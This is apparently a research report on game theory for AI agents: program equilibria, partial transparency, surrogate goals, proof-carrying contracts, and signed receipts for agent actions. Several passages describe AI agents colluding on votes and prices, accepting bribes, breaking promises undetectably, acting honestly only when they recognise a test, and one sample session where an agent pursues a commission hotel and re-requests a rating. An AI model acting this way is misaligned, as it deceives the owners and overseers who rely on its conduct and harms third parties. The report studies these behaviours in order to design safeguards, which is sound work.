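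The supplier can then make the harmless threat instead. Carrying it out still costs the supplier 15, and the agent is just as likely to give in, so the supplier loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and the supplier burns the money, the owner loses nothing instead of 30.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, an idea Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed earlier. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines these as changes to the players' programs that leave every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. The owner therefore doesn't have to guess whether the supplier will make a threat or who would win if it did. Committing to ignore threats, by contrast, can make both sides worse off.

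A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, since the agent gives in as often as before and its owner still loses 10 each time. The supplier also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the real threat, although this could backfire against a supplier that ignores the surrogate goal. The two threats must also have the same consequences for the supplier. If cutting off deliveries would expose it to a lawsuit and burning money would not, the surrogate goal makes threats less risky and could encourage more of them.

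The supplier must believe that the agent really treats the two threats alike, which is hard to achieve with a language model. A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tested a method with three separate steps:

1. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the corresponding real threat.
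3. In a fresh session that contains no mention of surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten message.

The experiments used 101 scenarios, such as one in which a fraudulent company threatens either to spread rumours about a restaurant or to burn its own money. The three-step method and additional training were about equally good at getting the model to respond the same way to both kinds of threat, and both did much better than simply instructing it to. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The additional training used GPT-3.5 in 2024, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about how current models behave.

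Before the researchers added instructions to prevent it, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. A coercer would hardly need a credible threat against an agent that behaves this way.

Renegotiation, another kind of safe Pareto improvement, uses programs that replace a bad outcome with one that is better for both sides. They do this if the original programs would have clashed and both programs have compatible renegotiation rules.

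These methods are easiest to trust when each side can read the other's program, but agents often see much less. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which might suit agents that can prove what they did but cannot show their code in advance.

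## What happens as agents see less of each other?

Two agents arranging a vote swap will seldom see each other's complete code. One might know only which company's model the other uses, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory of program equilibrium to cases like these. In their model, each owner submits a program from a fixed list, and the other owner's program receives a belief about which one it is, meaning a probability for each program on the list.

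A transparency map determines what the counterpart believes about an agent's program, for each program the owner could submit. If the counterpart always assigns 100% probability to the true program, the agents can read each other completely. If the counterpart's belief is the same whatever the owner submits, the agents learn nothing about each other's programs.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the steel agent's owner can use model A or model B and can instruct either one to keep its promises or to break them, which makes four possible programs. The paint agent can see the model but not the instruction, so when it meets model A, it assigns a 50% probability to "A, keeps promises" and 50% to "A, breaks promises".

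### Changes that leave no trace

The steel agent's owner can now change the instruction from "keep" to "break", and the paint agent's belief stays the same. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation, a change in what a program does that leaves everything its counterpart can observe unchanged. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, there is a replacement program that:

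- gives the counterpart the same belief as the original program
- takes the chosen action when it receives that belief

Their main theorem about partial transparency is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players don't choose at random.) In that case, letting players submit programs that respond to each other doesn't change what they can achieve.

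The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and look at what the paint agent does in it.
2. Find the steel agent's best reply to that action. The steel agent's owner has a replacement program that plays this best reply and looks the same to the paint agent.
3. If the owner submits the replacement, the paint agent receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before.
4. The owner could therefore always get the payoff from a best reply. Since nobody gains by switching programs in an equilibrium, the steel agent must already have been playing a best reply.
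5. The same argument applies to the paint agent. Two actions that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium.

The players can still reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game if each submits a program that ignores its beliefs and always plays its equilibrium action.

In the vote swap, that leaves only mutual defection, so the deal fails. It fails even if only one of the two agents is hidden. By steps 1 to 4, the hidden agent must be playing a best reply, which means breaking its promise, and the other agent then does better by breaking its promise too.

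If an agent's counterpart can't detect its deviations, the agent is in effect receipt-free towards that counterpart. (This interpretation is original to this report.) A voter without a receipt leaves a vote buyer with the same evidence however they vote. Similarly, the agent leaves its counterpart with the same belief whatever it does. However, that belief is about what the agent will do, whereas a receipt is about what the voter has already done.

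The transparency map also has to include what an agent could choose to reveal. Receipt-freeness has to hold even for a voter who wants to prove how they voted. Similarly, if the steel agent could send the paint agent a verifiable copy of its code, the map would have to count that copy as something the paint agent can see. An agent that declined to send one would look suspicious, as in the earlier examples of optional secrecy.

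The theorem applies regardless of how a deal affects anyone else. It rules out harmless and collusive vote swaps alike, because both have the same payoffs. It also rules out some threats. When the supplier threatens to cut off deliveries, the agent's owner is better off if the agent refuses, whatever the supplier then does. An agent with undetectable deviations therefore refuses in every pure equilibrium, and the supplier gains nothing by threatening. This assumes that the supplier can't see the vote before deciding whether to cut off deliveries, so the ballot has to be receipt-free as well.

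Agents can often deviate in ways that tests don't detect. If the paint agent gives the steel agent 100 practice votes, the steel agent can keep its promise in all of them and break it in the real vote, as long as it can tell which vote is real. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if an agent can't distinguish the real situation from a test, and they connect the problem to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

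Deviations can be undetectable only if every group of programs that look alike contains at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four such groups, so the counterpart can form at most four different beliefs.

### How much visibility is enough for cooperation?

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on the cases between full visibility and none. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the vote swap, and eight programs:

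- One always cooperates and another always defects.
- Four run the counterpart's program against simple test programs and base their choice on the results. TitForTatBot, for example, does whatever the counterpart would do to a program that always cooperates.
- DupocBot is a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the counterpart will defect.

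Under partial transparency, each program works out how it would treat every program its counterpart might be. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution.

The experiments used two kinds of signal. Programs are hard to tell apart under the behavioural signal if they act alike against the eight programs, and under the syntactic signal if their code is similar. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes.

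For example, their formula for the behavioural signal implies that at a transparency just over 0.5, an agent facing TitForTatBot receives a belief that assigns 71% probability to TitForTatBot, about 10% each to DupocBot and one other program, and about 10% in total to the remaining five. If the agent is a TitForTatBot, it would cooperate with five of the eight programs, whose probabilities add up to 86%. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9. When it faces the program that always defects, the probabilities of those five add up to only 30%, so it defects at either level of caution.

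Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations that start as random mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. At a caution of 0.8 with the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The other levels of caution have similar thresholds:

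| Caution | Lowest transparency with full cooperation, behavioural signal | Lowest transparency with full cooperation, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above the transparency threshold, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but no simulated population settled on it. Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled and their members cooperated about 20% of the time.

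Because of the threshold, a designer who wants to prevent collusion may achieve nothing by hiding a little more information. At a caution of 0.8, agents still cooperate fully under the behavioural signal when transparency falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The designer may also not know how cautious the agents are, and agents that cooperate whenever the odds are even can collude when they know very little about each other.

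The thresholds don't follow from the theorem. At any transparency above 0, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs, whereas undetectable deviations would allow at most four. A program that recognised exact beliefs could identify its counterpart even at a transparency of 0.01. The eight programs can't, because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution. More capable agents might therefore collude with less information than the table suggests. This argument is original to this report, and it would be weaker if the beliefs contained random errors.

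The results also depend on an open question in logic. DupocBot sometimes has to prove that another program will cooperate, when that program cooperates only because it fails to find a proof that would make it defect. Proving that such a search must fail can take a longer proof than the search itself allowed, and nobody knows in general how much longer. For the two pairings this affects, the table assumes that the proofs are too long for DupocBot to find. If they aren't, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperation also appears in separate bands of low transparency. Reducing transparency could then move the agents from defection back into cooperation.

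These results come from eight short, hand-written programs playing one game. Using ten programs instead of eight lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation at full transparency from 100% to 97.5%, so the choice of programs matters somewhat. Duclaux and colleagues expect frontier language models to collude more when they can see more of each other, but they didn't test any.

### Commitments seen through noise

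An earlier economics paper, *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1992), studies a leader who commits to an action and a follower who sees that action with occasional errors. It finds that the usual advantage of moving first disappears "when there is even a slight amount of noise".

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this result with a game similar to Bagwell's own example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

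| | Follower chooses A | Follower chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses A | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses B | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader. So if the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader gets 4.80 from A and 3.20 from B, and chooses A.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose A, it will treat any sign of B as an error and choose A regardless. The leader can then switch to B and collect 6.40. So the two can't settle on A, and the only pure equilibrium left is for both to choose B, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

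Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players choose at random. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader chooses A 99% of the time. A sign of B is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower takes it seriously and responds with B about half the time, which is enough to keep the leader choosing A nearly always. As the noise shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect visibility. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games, including those with several leaders and followers, at least one of the outcomes that perfect visibility allows can still be approximated when there is a little noise.

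Huck and Müller's experiment supports the critics. Twenty leaders played five rounds in each version of the game, with a different follower each time. By the last round, 19 of the 20 chose A with 1% noise and 14 chose it with 10% noise. With no noise, also only 14 chose A, apparently because some players had become bored and wanted to try something else.

In Bagwell's model, the leader's commitment is fragile because the follower decides how to respond after seeing the signal. An owner who submits a program, by contrast, has already fixed how it will respond. The program can keep reacting to a warning sign even when the sign is probably an error, so the threat of a reaction remains.

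### Cooperating with similar agents

Programs can cooperate even when each sees only a single noisy number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), that number measures how different the two programs are. One simple kind of program has a threshold between 0 and 1 and cooperates if the number it sees is no larger than the threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

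If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate, and with the payoffs of the vote swap each gets 2. If the steel agent's owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often, the steel agent defects 20% of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2. But the programs are also less similar, so the paint agent defects 10% of the time, which lowers the steel agent's payoff by 0.3. Overall, the steel agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

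Making the random error larger doesn't break this equilibrium if the owners raise their thresholds to match, but any change in an agent's behaviour must still affect the measure. If the measure is constant, it gives no information about behaviour, and the only equilibria left are those of the original game.

Similarity may also produce fairer deals than readable code does. In symmetric games like the vote swap, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure of difference is reasonable. This would rule out the earlier deal in which the steel agent exploits the paint agent.

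Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect. When networks were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

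Language models often respond to similarity without special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at higher similarities. These rates come from only ten answers at each level, but the differences between models are large.

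Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from benchmarks on subjects as different as science and moral dilemmas, and the choice of benchmark hardly affected how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A benchmark score can't enforce a deal, because an owner could add one instruction about vote swaps that no benchmark question would reveal. The agent could then break its promise without changing its score, which is an undetectable deviation.

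### Paying to look

An agent may be able to see what its counterpart will do, but only at a cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice turns the assistant down if she has no way to check whether it is honest.

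Now suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a test environment and learn what it will do. In equilibrium, Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. If Alice always checked, Bobble would always be honest, and checking would waste money. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so both are much better off than with no deal.

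If checking becomes cheaper, Alice checks just as often, but Bobble cheats less. When a check costs $1,000, Alice still checks five times in six, and Bobble cheats only 1% of the time. Given these payoffs, checking is no longer worthwhile if it costs more than $20,000, and the deal fails.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, low-cost simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both sides. But *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader gives both players the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. In Alice's case, checking stays worthwhile because Bobble occasionally cheats.

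Simulation also has practical weaknesses. Bobble could share fake code or change the code after Alice has checked it, and the assistant might behave well only when it recognises a test. The model assumes that none of this happens and that the simulation predicts even the assistant's random choices.

Some deals depend on one side being unable to simulate the other. In another of their examples, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them protects the money with a four-letter password. Without simulation the business goes ahead, because if the other partner tried to steal the money, they would almost certainly guess wrong and go to jail. If that partner can easily simulate the choice of password, they can take all the money. The partner who would set the password expects this and refuses to start the business.

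## When does removing proof block cooperation worth having?

Hiding a password from a business partner can make a deal possible, but more often a deal fails because one side can't see what the other did. If agents can break a deal undetected, this rules out harmless deals as well as collusive ones, so a designer who wants to remove proof needs to know what the harmless deals are worth.

### A trade in inspections

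In an example made up for this report, a software firm and an accounting firm agree to inspect each other's work. The software firm's agent will search the accounting firm's computer systems for security faults, and the accounting firm's agent will search the software firm's books for errors. Each inspection uses computing time worth 4 and is worth 10 to the firm that receives it.

Neither firm can judge an inspection from the report. An agent that searched thoroughly and found nothing sends the same clean report as an agent that never looked. The payoffs are as follows, with the software firm's first:

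| | Accountants' agent inspects | Accountants' agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm's agent inspects | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| Software firm's agent skips | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Skipping saves a firm 4 whatever the other agent does, so both agents skip. The firms exchange worthless reports and forgo the 12 they could have gained together.

Recent language models do forgo gains like this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including one about trust. In that game, if an investor invests and a partner shares the returns, each gets 10. If the investor keeps the money and the partner wouldn't have shared, each gets 4, so the pair is again 12 worse off. When the models played once and couldn't enforce a deal, all of them defected throughout.

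Proof can restore the trade. Each agent could use remote attestation to prove that its inspection program ran and finished. Both agents would then send their reports to a small program that releases them only if both proofs are valid. An agent that skipped its inspection would receive nothing, so if each firm expected the other to inspect, both would inspect and each would gain 6.

Weaker evidence makes this trade harder in the same way that it makes bribery harder. Suppose each firm puts down a deposit and loses it to the other if the evidence indicates that its agent skipped an inspection. The deposit must be at least 4/δ, where 4 is the cost of an inspection and δ is the distinguishing gap. That is 4 with perfect evidence, 8 when the gap is 0.5, and 40 when it is 0.1. The smallest bribe that works follows the same formula, with the cost of obeying in place of the cost of an inspection,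 so noise raises both amounts by the same factor.

### Revealing a secret under conditions

Sometimes an agent could prove something useful but doesn't because the proof would reveal too much. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show how agents could escape this problem, which they illustrate with two countries on the verge of war.

The numbers in this example are original to this report. Country A offers to split a territory worth 100 with country B, and they fight if B refuses. Each side loses 10 by fighting. B wins 30% of the time if its army is weak and 70% if it is strong, so a weak B accepts any share of at least 20, while a strong B accepts only 60 or more. A doesn't know B's strength but thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. Offering 20 brings A an average of 68, while offering 60 brings it only 40, so A offers 20, and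 B goes to war if it is strong. The war destroys 20 that the two countries could have shared.

B could let inspectors in to confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. A sneak attack there would gain A 5 and lose B 15. A would lose 20 by attacking the wrong site, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. After an inspection, A would offer 60 and then attack, leaving B with 45. A strong B expects 60 from war, so it refuses the inspection. The unravelling argument, in which everyone with good news proves it, fails here because proving strength also reveals the weak point.

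DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that reads the other side's device before it decides what to reveal. B's device could contain these rules:

- If A's device commits A to offer 70 to a strong B and 20 to a weak B, and to leave the weak point alone, admit the inspectors and accept the offer.
- Otherwise, reveal nothing and fight.

A's device contains matching rules. A strong B now gets 70 instead of 60, a weak B gets 20 as before, and A's average rises from 68 to 70. If A submits a device that would attack the weak point, A never learns where the weak point is.

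They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it and kept their own secrets from it. The theorem requires that parties can withhold private information but can't fake it, which matters because a weak B would like to claim the 70. Each device must also be able to read the others and must control what its owner does. If the deal involves chance, the parties need a shared source of random numbers.

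Devices that recognise only one exact counterpart would be as fragile as the copy-matching programs in the vote swap. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version that simulates the other side's program and occasionally cooperates without waiting for the result. If it does so 1% of the time, their formula implies a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

In practice, an agent's code may contain the secret it is trying to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can read each other completely but report only what their devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to reveal, the environment deletes its contents. In 2023 they wrote that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and power to commit, and presented the theory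 as an ideal to work towards.

### A proof with every action

The other side can check each action before an agent takes it, instead of reading the agent's code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must attach a mathematical proof to everything it does under a contract.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract is a set of precise statements that a computer can check:

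- Spending must never exceed €2,000, including fees.
- The agent may send the passport only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a model and prompt that both sides chose beforehand.
- The agency receives €300, held in escrow, once the agent proves that it has made the bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

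The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign. When the agent wants to make a booking, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove. The proof has to show that the booking would keep every clause true, no matter what happens next or what facts are hidden from the agent. The agent supplies the proof, and the Airlock makes the booking only after checking that the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the agent can do the search without anyone having to trust it.

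In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again, and gets the same recorded 5. Later it reads a fraudulent email asking for the passport, which the Airlock does not send. The Airlock does not need to detect the agent's bad motive or the fraud.

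Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the agency can collect its payment only when the goal holds, and that the family can't block the payment then. They wrote a version of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

These guarantees hold only if the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, the records match reality, and the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. The contract must also express what the two sides meant. One that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates can still enforce a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical tests to later work, so nobody yet knows how often agents could find their proofs in time or what that would cost.

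The Airlock also keeps a log of every accepted action with its proof, which both sides can read. This log is useful to the family, but in the contract vote it would prove to the supplier how the agent voted. The supplier could put a bribe in escrow and have the agent hand its voting credential to the Airlock, which would release the money once the agent had voted as instructed. False credentials would defeat this scheme, because the Airlock couldn't tell them from real ones. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding agreements can sustain harmful coordination or strengthen threats, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

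### Innocent agents that can't prove it

A system that accepts only proof treats an agent that behaved well but can't prove it the same as one that misbehaved. The examples below are original to this report.

Suppose the travel agent has committed €1,700 and wants to book a room for €280, plus a booking fee of up to €40. The fee would turn out to be €10, for a total of €1,990. But the agent can prove only that the total won't exceed €2,020, so the Airlock blocks the booking even though it would have broken no rule. This is tolerable in exchange for protection against dishonest agents, because the agent learns why the Airlock refused and can look for a cheaper room.

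Lost proofs do more damage when firms trade inspections. If an honest agent's proof fails 20% of the time, perhaps because of a hardware fault, both proofs are valid in only 64% of trades. Each firm then pays 4 for an average benefit of 6.4, so its gain falls from 6 to 2.4. If proofs fail more than about 37% of the time, honest firms lose money by trading and will stop, even though nobody has cheated.

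In the contract vote, nobody can prove how an agent voted. Suppose the worse supplier wins by three votes to two, and everyone knows that it offered bribes and that no honest agent would have chosen it. Each company then knows only that its agent is 60% likely to be guilty. If all five companies replace their agents, two will lose an agent that voted as instructed. Letting agents publicly prove their votes would clear the innocent ones, but it would also bring back the bribery, because the supplier could demand the same proof. The companies would need a proof that convinces only the agent's owner.

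### Telling a bribe from a trade

The supplier and the accounting firm both want to pay an agent for something it can prove. Four questions, original to this report, help explain why a designer should stop the supplier but help the accounting firm.

| | Contract vote | Trade in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay for the proof? | The supplier, which has no vote | The firm that receives the inspection |
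| Is the action the agent's own to sell? | No, the vote decides what all five companies get | Yes, it is the agent's own work |
| Do outsiders bear the cost? | Yes, companies that refused the bribe also get the worse component | No |
| Can people check the outcome without checking the individual action? | Yes, they can verify the count | Not from the report, which looks the same either way |

The quickest check is to ask who would pay for the proof, but it is the least reliable, because a company with a good reason would also pay for proof of how its own agent voted.

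An agent has no right to sell an action it owes to other people, such as a vote, a review or a report of wrongdoing. These are useful only if they reflect what the agent knows or what its owner wants, and paying for particular content makes them less useful to everyone else. Some proof may still be harmless. A marketplace can require proof that a reviewer bought the product, then publish only the average rating so that no seller can check what a particular reviewer wrote. Investigators need evidence that the wrongdoing happened, but they may not need to reveal who reported it.

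Harm to outsiders matters most when the answers differ. In the vote swap over steel and paint, both agents want the proof for themselves, but each is trading a vote that affects three other companies. Whether to prevent the swap depends on whether it harms those companies.

People lose less from being unable to prove their actions when they can still check the outcome. The five companies can verify the vote count, so they know the result is correct without receipts for individual votes. The two firms have no equivalent check, so without proof they can't trade at all.

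### When price transparency helps a cartel

Sellers' prices are a harder case. If AI agents set prices and publish them, customers can find the cheapest seller. But a price-fixing cartel needs proof that no member has cut its price, and the published prices provide it.

The four questions give conflicting answers. Customers and rival sellers would both pay for the information. A seller may set its own price but owes it to its customers not to fix that price with rivals. A cartel harms customers, but secrecy harms them too. They can check the price they pay, but not whether competition would have lowered it.

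*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents that set prices over hundreds of rounds. When both agents could see each other's past prices and were told to value future profits, they settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When only one could see the other's past prices, they settled 7% above it. The agent without the information kept its price steady and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices, and the rival then undercut it. The paper doesn't report a test in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so some of the fall may come from the imbalance between the agents rather than from the secrecy.

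*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, which found that profit margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That finding concerns who uses the software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of visible prices.

One compromise is to publish information that is too old or too general for a cartel to police its members. A calculation made for this report shows why that could work. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at the cartel price and 6 a day at the competitive price. A seller that secretly undercuts the other earns 18 a day until its rival responds. If the rival sees the cut the next day, the cheater gains 8 once and then loses 4 a day, so two days of competition cancel the gain. If the rival sees only monthly averages, and can't work out what happened from its own sales, the cheater gains 240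 over 30 days. Cancelling that would take 60 days of competition, so the temptation to cheat is much stronger.

Simulations in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) support the same conclusion. The pricing algorithms updated at different times, and their collusion was much more fragile when they responded to a rival's average price since their own last update than when they responded to its current price. The paper therefore recommends that platforms give algorithms time-averaged statistics, while warning that less transparency also harms consumers. For example, last month's average price is of little use to a customer choosing where to buy petrol today.

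Where possible, it is better to separate the information customers need from the information only rivals need. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission made container-shipping companies stop announcing future price rises that didn't bind them. This removed a way for the companies to signal to one another, and it did little harm to customers because they couldn't buy at the announced prices.

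Current prices can't be separated as easily, because a rival's agent can pose as a customer and ask for a quote. For these prices, the number of sellers may matter more than the publication rule. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Each figure comes from ten runs in one simulated market, but the results suggest that publishing every price is much safer in a market with many sellers than in one with two or three.

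### Managing with less proof

Agents that can't prove what they did can sometimes make payment depend on the result. In the trade in inspections, the accounting firm could plant a harmless security fault in its own systems and pay only if the software firm's agent finds it. Suppose an agent that searches properly finds a planted fault 90% of the time, and one that skips the search never does. The distinguishing gap is then 0.9, so a payment of about 4.44 is enough to make the search worthwhile. With two planted faults, an honest agent has a 99% chance of finding at least one. These figures are original to this report. The result would convince few outsiders, because the accountants could have told the agent where to look.

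Online payment systems already use a simpler form of this idea. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes an escrow for purchases by AI agents, which holds the buyer's money until there is evidence that the seller has delivered. The weak point is the source of that evidence. The protocol treats the seller's own order or booking system as the authority on delivery, although the parties can add an arbiter to settle disputes. Other systems have a separate agent, called an evaluator, judge the quality of the work before releasing the money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of such systems, points out that the two sides then need to trust each other less but the evaluator more. A seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or flood the pool of candidates with evaluators of its own.

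Repeated dealing can also replace some proof, since a firm that cheats risks losing future trades. If the two firms would always discover a skipped inspection and then stop trading, honesty pays as long as there is at least a 40% chance of another trade after each one. But suppose a skipped inspection comes to light only one time in five, for example because a missed fault later causes trouble. The chance of another trade must then be at least 77%. If skipped inspections never come to light, repetition doesn't help at all. (This calculation, also original to this report, assumes that the firms never suspect an honest agent.)

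In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, cooperation that relied on repetition fell drastically when the models kept changing partners, even though they could see their new partners' records. The most effective arrangements were contracts that tied payments to the players' actions, and mediators that acted on the players' behalf. Such contracts still require proof, because someone has to establish what each player did before anyone is paid.

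The firms could instead hand their inspections to a mediator, a third party that carries out both inspections if both firms sign up and neither if only one does. Neither agent then has to prove anything to the other, but both firms have to trust the mediator. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that a mediator that vouches for agents' private information could take bribes to misreport it at no risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the cheating. The firms would therefore still need proof from the mediator.

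## Can an agent prove its conduct to its owner and to no one else?

In the contract vote, if a record shows a company how its agent voted, the agent could also use it to prove its vote to the supplier. Adding noise to the record would make it less useful to both the company and the supplier. The company needs evidence that would convince it but not anyone else who got a copy.

### The spread of signed receipts

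Developers have mostly been building systems that let an agent prove its conduct to others as well as its owner. Since 2025, many have released or proposed systems that produce signed records of what an agent does, also called receipts. Typically, software around the agent records each tool it uses, the result and the time, and signs the record. Without something like this, a faulty or hacked agent can write anything in its own log.

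Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for receipts that anyone with the signer's public key can check offline. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) would require every receipt to record the action, its outcome and the person the agent was acting for. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) keeps its receipts in a Merkle tree, a data structure that makes later changes easy to detect, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, compared seven receipt systems and found that in most of them the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform or its operator.

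A vote buyer also wants a record that anyone can check. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and identifiers that link records, and recommends limiting who can read the logs and how long they are kept. Those limits help protect receipts from thieves, but they don't stop an agent from copying a receipt for the supplier as soon as it votes.

The EU AI Act also requires record-keeping. High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). The companies that provide the systems have the same six-month duty (Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

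These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that chooses between component suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but agents in more sensitive jobs would.

The three articles require logs, but they don't require the logs to be signed or to convince outsiders. A record that only the owner and the regulator can rely on might therefore be enough. Technical standards could settle this, but most don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that companies should log not only tool calls and errors but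 also how people delegate to AI systems and oversee them. These additional records would give a coercer more to demand.

### Evidence the owner could have made up

The simplest way to convince only one party is to share a secret key with that party. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that carry a short code calculated from their contents and a secret key. The software that runs the agent keeps the key, so the language model can't forge a receipt for an action it never took.

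Checking such a code requires the same key as making it. Suppose the ballot box and an agent's owner share a key, and the box sends the owner a coded message stating how the agent voted. The owner knows it didn't write the message, so the box must have. If the owner shows the message and the key to the supplier, the supplier can't tell whether the box or the owner wrote the message.

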